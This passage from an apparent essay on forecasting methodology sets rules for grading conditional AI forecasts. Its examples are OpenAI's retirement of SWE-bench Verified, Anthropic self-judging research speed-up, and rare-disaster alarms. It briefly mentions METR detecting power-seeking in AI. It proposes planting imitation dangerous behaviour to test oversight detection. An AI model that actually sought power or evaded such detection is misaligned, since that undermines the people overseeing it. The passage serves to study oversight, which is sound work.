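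The Conditional Trees questions will provide a test after 2030. The average probabilities in the table above imply that the experts expected 2.9 of the seven signposts to fire and the superforecasters expected 2.4. If the signposts were independent, the chance that none fired would be 1.6% by the experts' figures and 5.3% by the superforecasters'. That result would count against both groups, but would favour the superforecasters over the experts by about three to one. However, the signposts are probably related, and the Forecasting Research Institute didn't measure how closely in its earlier project. The institute expects, for example, that a world where METR finds power-seeking is more likely to be one where AI can write and deploy AI by itself.

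### Rules for missing measurements and interested judges

A firing rate means little if X happened but nobody reported it. Four rules, all published with the forecast, cover most of these cases.

The forecast should have an expiry date. Otherwise, a forecaster can always say that the signpost hasn't fired yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends concrete triggers tied to observable indicators, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a good start, but a grader would still need a deadline and, for the second, a way to measure how much of AI research is automated.

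The forecast should also name an outside judge and a date for the ruling. The judge needs access to the evidence and shouldn't gain from either answer. A developer might want investors to think its research is accelerating and regulators to think it isn't, so it can be hard to guess even which way it is biased.

The forecaster should name a substitute measure, with its own threshold, in case the original disappears. METR's tests may be unable to measure an 8-hour horizon at 80% reliability, so A and B might specify a score on another set of long tasks. They should set the threshold using the scores of models that have taken both tests. Setting it after the original test has disappeared would let them choose whether the condition counts as met.

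If forecasters rewrite their own criterion in a way that prevents anyone from judging the original, the grader should count it as a miss and give every affected forecast the worse of its two possible scores. Treating X as not having happened would reward B, whose 0.1 forecast of X would get a Brier score of 0.01. Under the stricter rule, B gets 0.81 for that forecast and 0.81 for the 0.9 given to "Y if X". Rewriting can then never improve a score. Forecasters who find a mistake can still publish a correction as a new forecast, as long as the old one stays open.

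The grader should penalize only whoever made the change. If METR changes its method, A and B have done nothing wrong, so the grader should use the substitute they named or, if they didn't name one, void the forecast.

### When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that developers used for years to compare AI models. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

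Suppose a forecaster had written in January 2026 that some outcome would follow if OpenAI reported a score of 95% by December. After February, the signpost could fail to fire only because OpenAI had stopped reporting scores. The threshold was also questionable, because about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, have flawed tests, and a model that failed all of them would score at most 84%. To reach 95%, a model would have to pass most of the flawed tests, either by guessing what they required or by having seen the answers, so the score might reflect the benchmark's flaws more than coding ability.

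With the four rules in place, the forecast would have run until December and named a judge other than OpenAI. The judge would have switched to a second coding benchmark in February, using a threshold chosen in January. An independent forecaster would have faced no penalty for the switch. If OpenAI had made the forecast, an outside judge should first have checked whether the audit was right, because automatically penalizing OpenAI for withdrawing a flawed test would encourage it to keep using one. In September, the research organization Epoch AI also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which supports OpenAI's decision.

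A grader shouldn't convert old scores to the new benchmark with a formula chosen afterwards, because models may rank differently on the two, particularly if some were trained on the old problems. If the forecaster named no substitute, the forecast is void, and the grader should record that the measurement was withdrawn, not that the signpost failed.

### When Anthropic judges its own research speed

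Anthropic has its own test for whether AI has brought a sustained doubling of research speed. A signpost based on that test would depend on Anthropic's judgment of itself. METR's 2026 estimate of about two had a wide range and was close enough to the threshold that the choice of judge could affect whether the signpost fired.

A grader could make this signpost usable by requiring METR's central estimate of the speed-up due to AI to reach two in each of two reviews six months apart, the second by the end of 2028. This would define "sustained" and stop people from choosing whichever end of METR's range they preferred. The signpost would not have fired on the 2026 figures, since the speed-up due to AI was about 1.7.

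An outside judge is less helpful if the developer controls which evidence gets published, as Anthropic did with METR's investigation. The rules should therefore list what the judge and the public must each see, such as Anthropic's capability index, including unreleased models. They should also name a substitute in case Anthropic changes its index, perhaps the pace of improvement on tests that outsiders can run.

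If Anthropic refused the judge access, an outside forecaster's claim would move to the substitute, but Anthropic's own forecasts would get the worse of their two possible scores. Suppose Anthropic had given the doubling a 0.1 chance. A refusal would give it a Brier score of 0.81, while an honest ruling that the doubling hadn't happened would give it 0.01. Anthropic would have a good reason to let the judge in. Nobody can impose such a score on a developer that hasn't published a forecast, and one that has may care more about keeping its research secret than about a bad score.

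### Alarms for rare disasters

One objection to penalizing signposts that never fire is that a good signpost for a rare disaster should hardly ever fire. People keep a smoke alarm even after ten years without a fire. Rewarding signposts for firing would encourage forecasters to watch for common, harmless events.

This objection is valid against any penalty based only on a signpost not firing, but it doesn't apply to a measure of informativeness that accounts for how rare the disaster is. The table compares two signposts, each with a 1% chance of firing. For each, it shows the expected Brier improvement as a fraction of the largest possible improvement, which would come from knowing Y.

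| Signpost | P(Y if X) | P(Y if not X) | Expected Brier improvement | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a rare disaster | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 81% |
| Unlikely signpost for a common outcome | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 3% |

The absolute improvements are similar because both signposts will probably not fire. But the alarm would detect most of the disasters, while the other signpost would miss nearly every case in which its outcome occurs. Graders should therefore use the share of the maximum when they compare signposts for outcomes that differ greatly in probability.

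Even this share leaves out how much a warning would be worth. If responding to the alarm costs 10 and prevents a loss of 1,000, the alarm is worth 0.01 × (0.9 × 1,000 − 10) = 8.9 on average, which may well justify the cost of watching it. The Forecasting Research Institute has suggested looking for "red and green flags", events that would greatly change one side's view even if they are very unlikely. Such signposts are worth watching, though they will rarely help identify a good forecaster.

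Silence is also very weak evidence that the alarm works. If a working alarm has a 1% chance of sounding each year, it has about a 90% chance of staying silent for ten years, while a disconnected alarm is certain to stay silent. Ten quiet years therefore barely distinguish the two, and the person who installed the alarm shouldn't get credit for them. Homeowners check their alarms by pressing the test button, and an AI developer could similarly plant a harmless imitation of the dangerous behaviour in a test system and see whether the outside judge reports it. A report would show that the alarm can detect the behaviour, although the forecast of what follows would still be untested.
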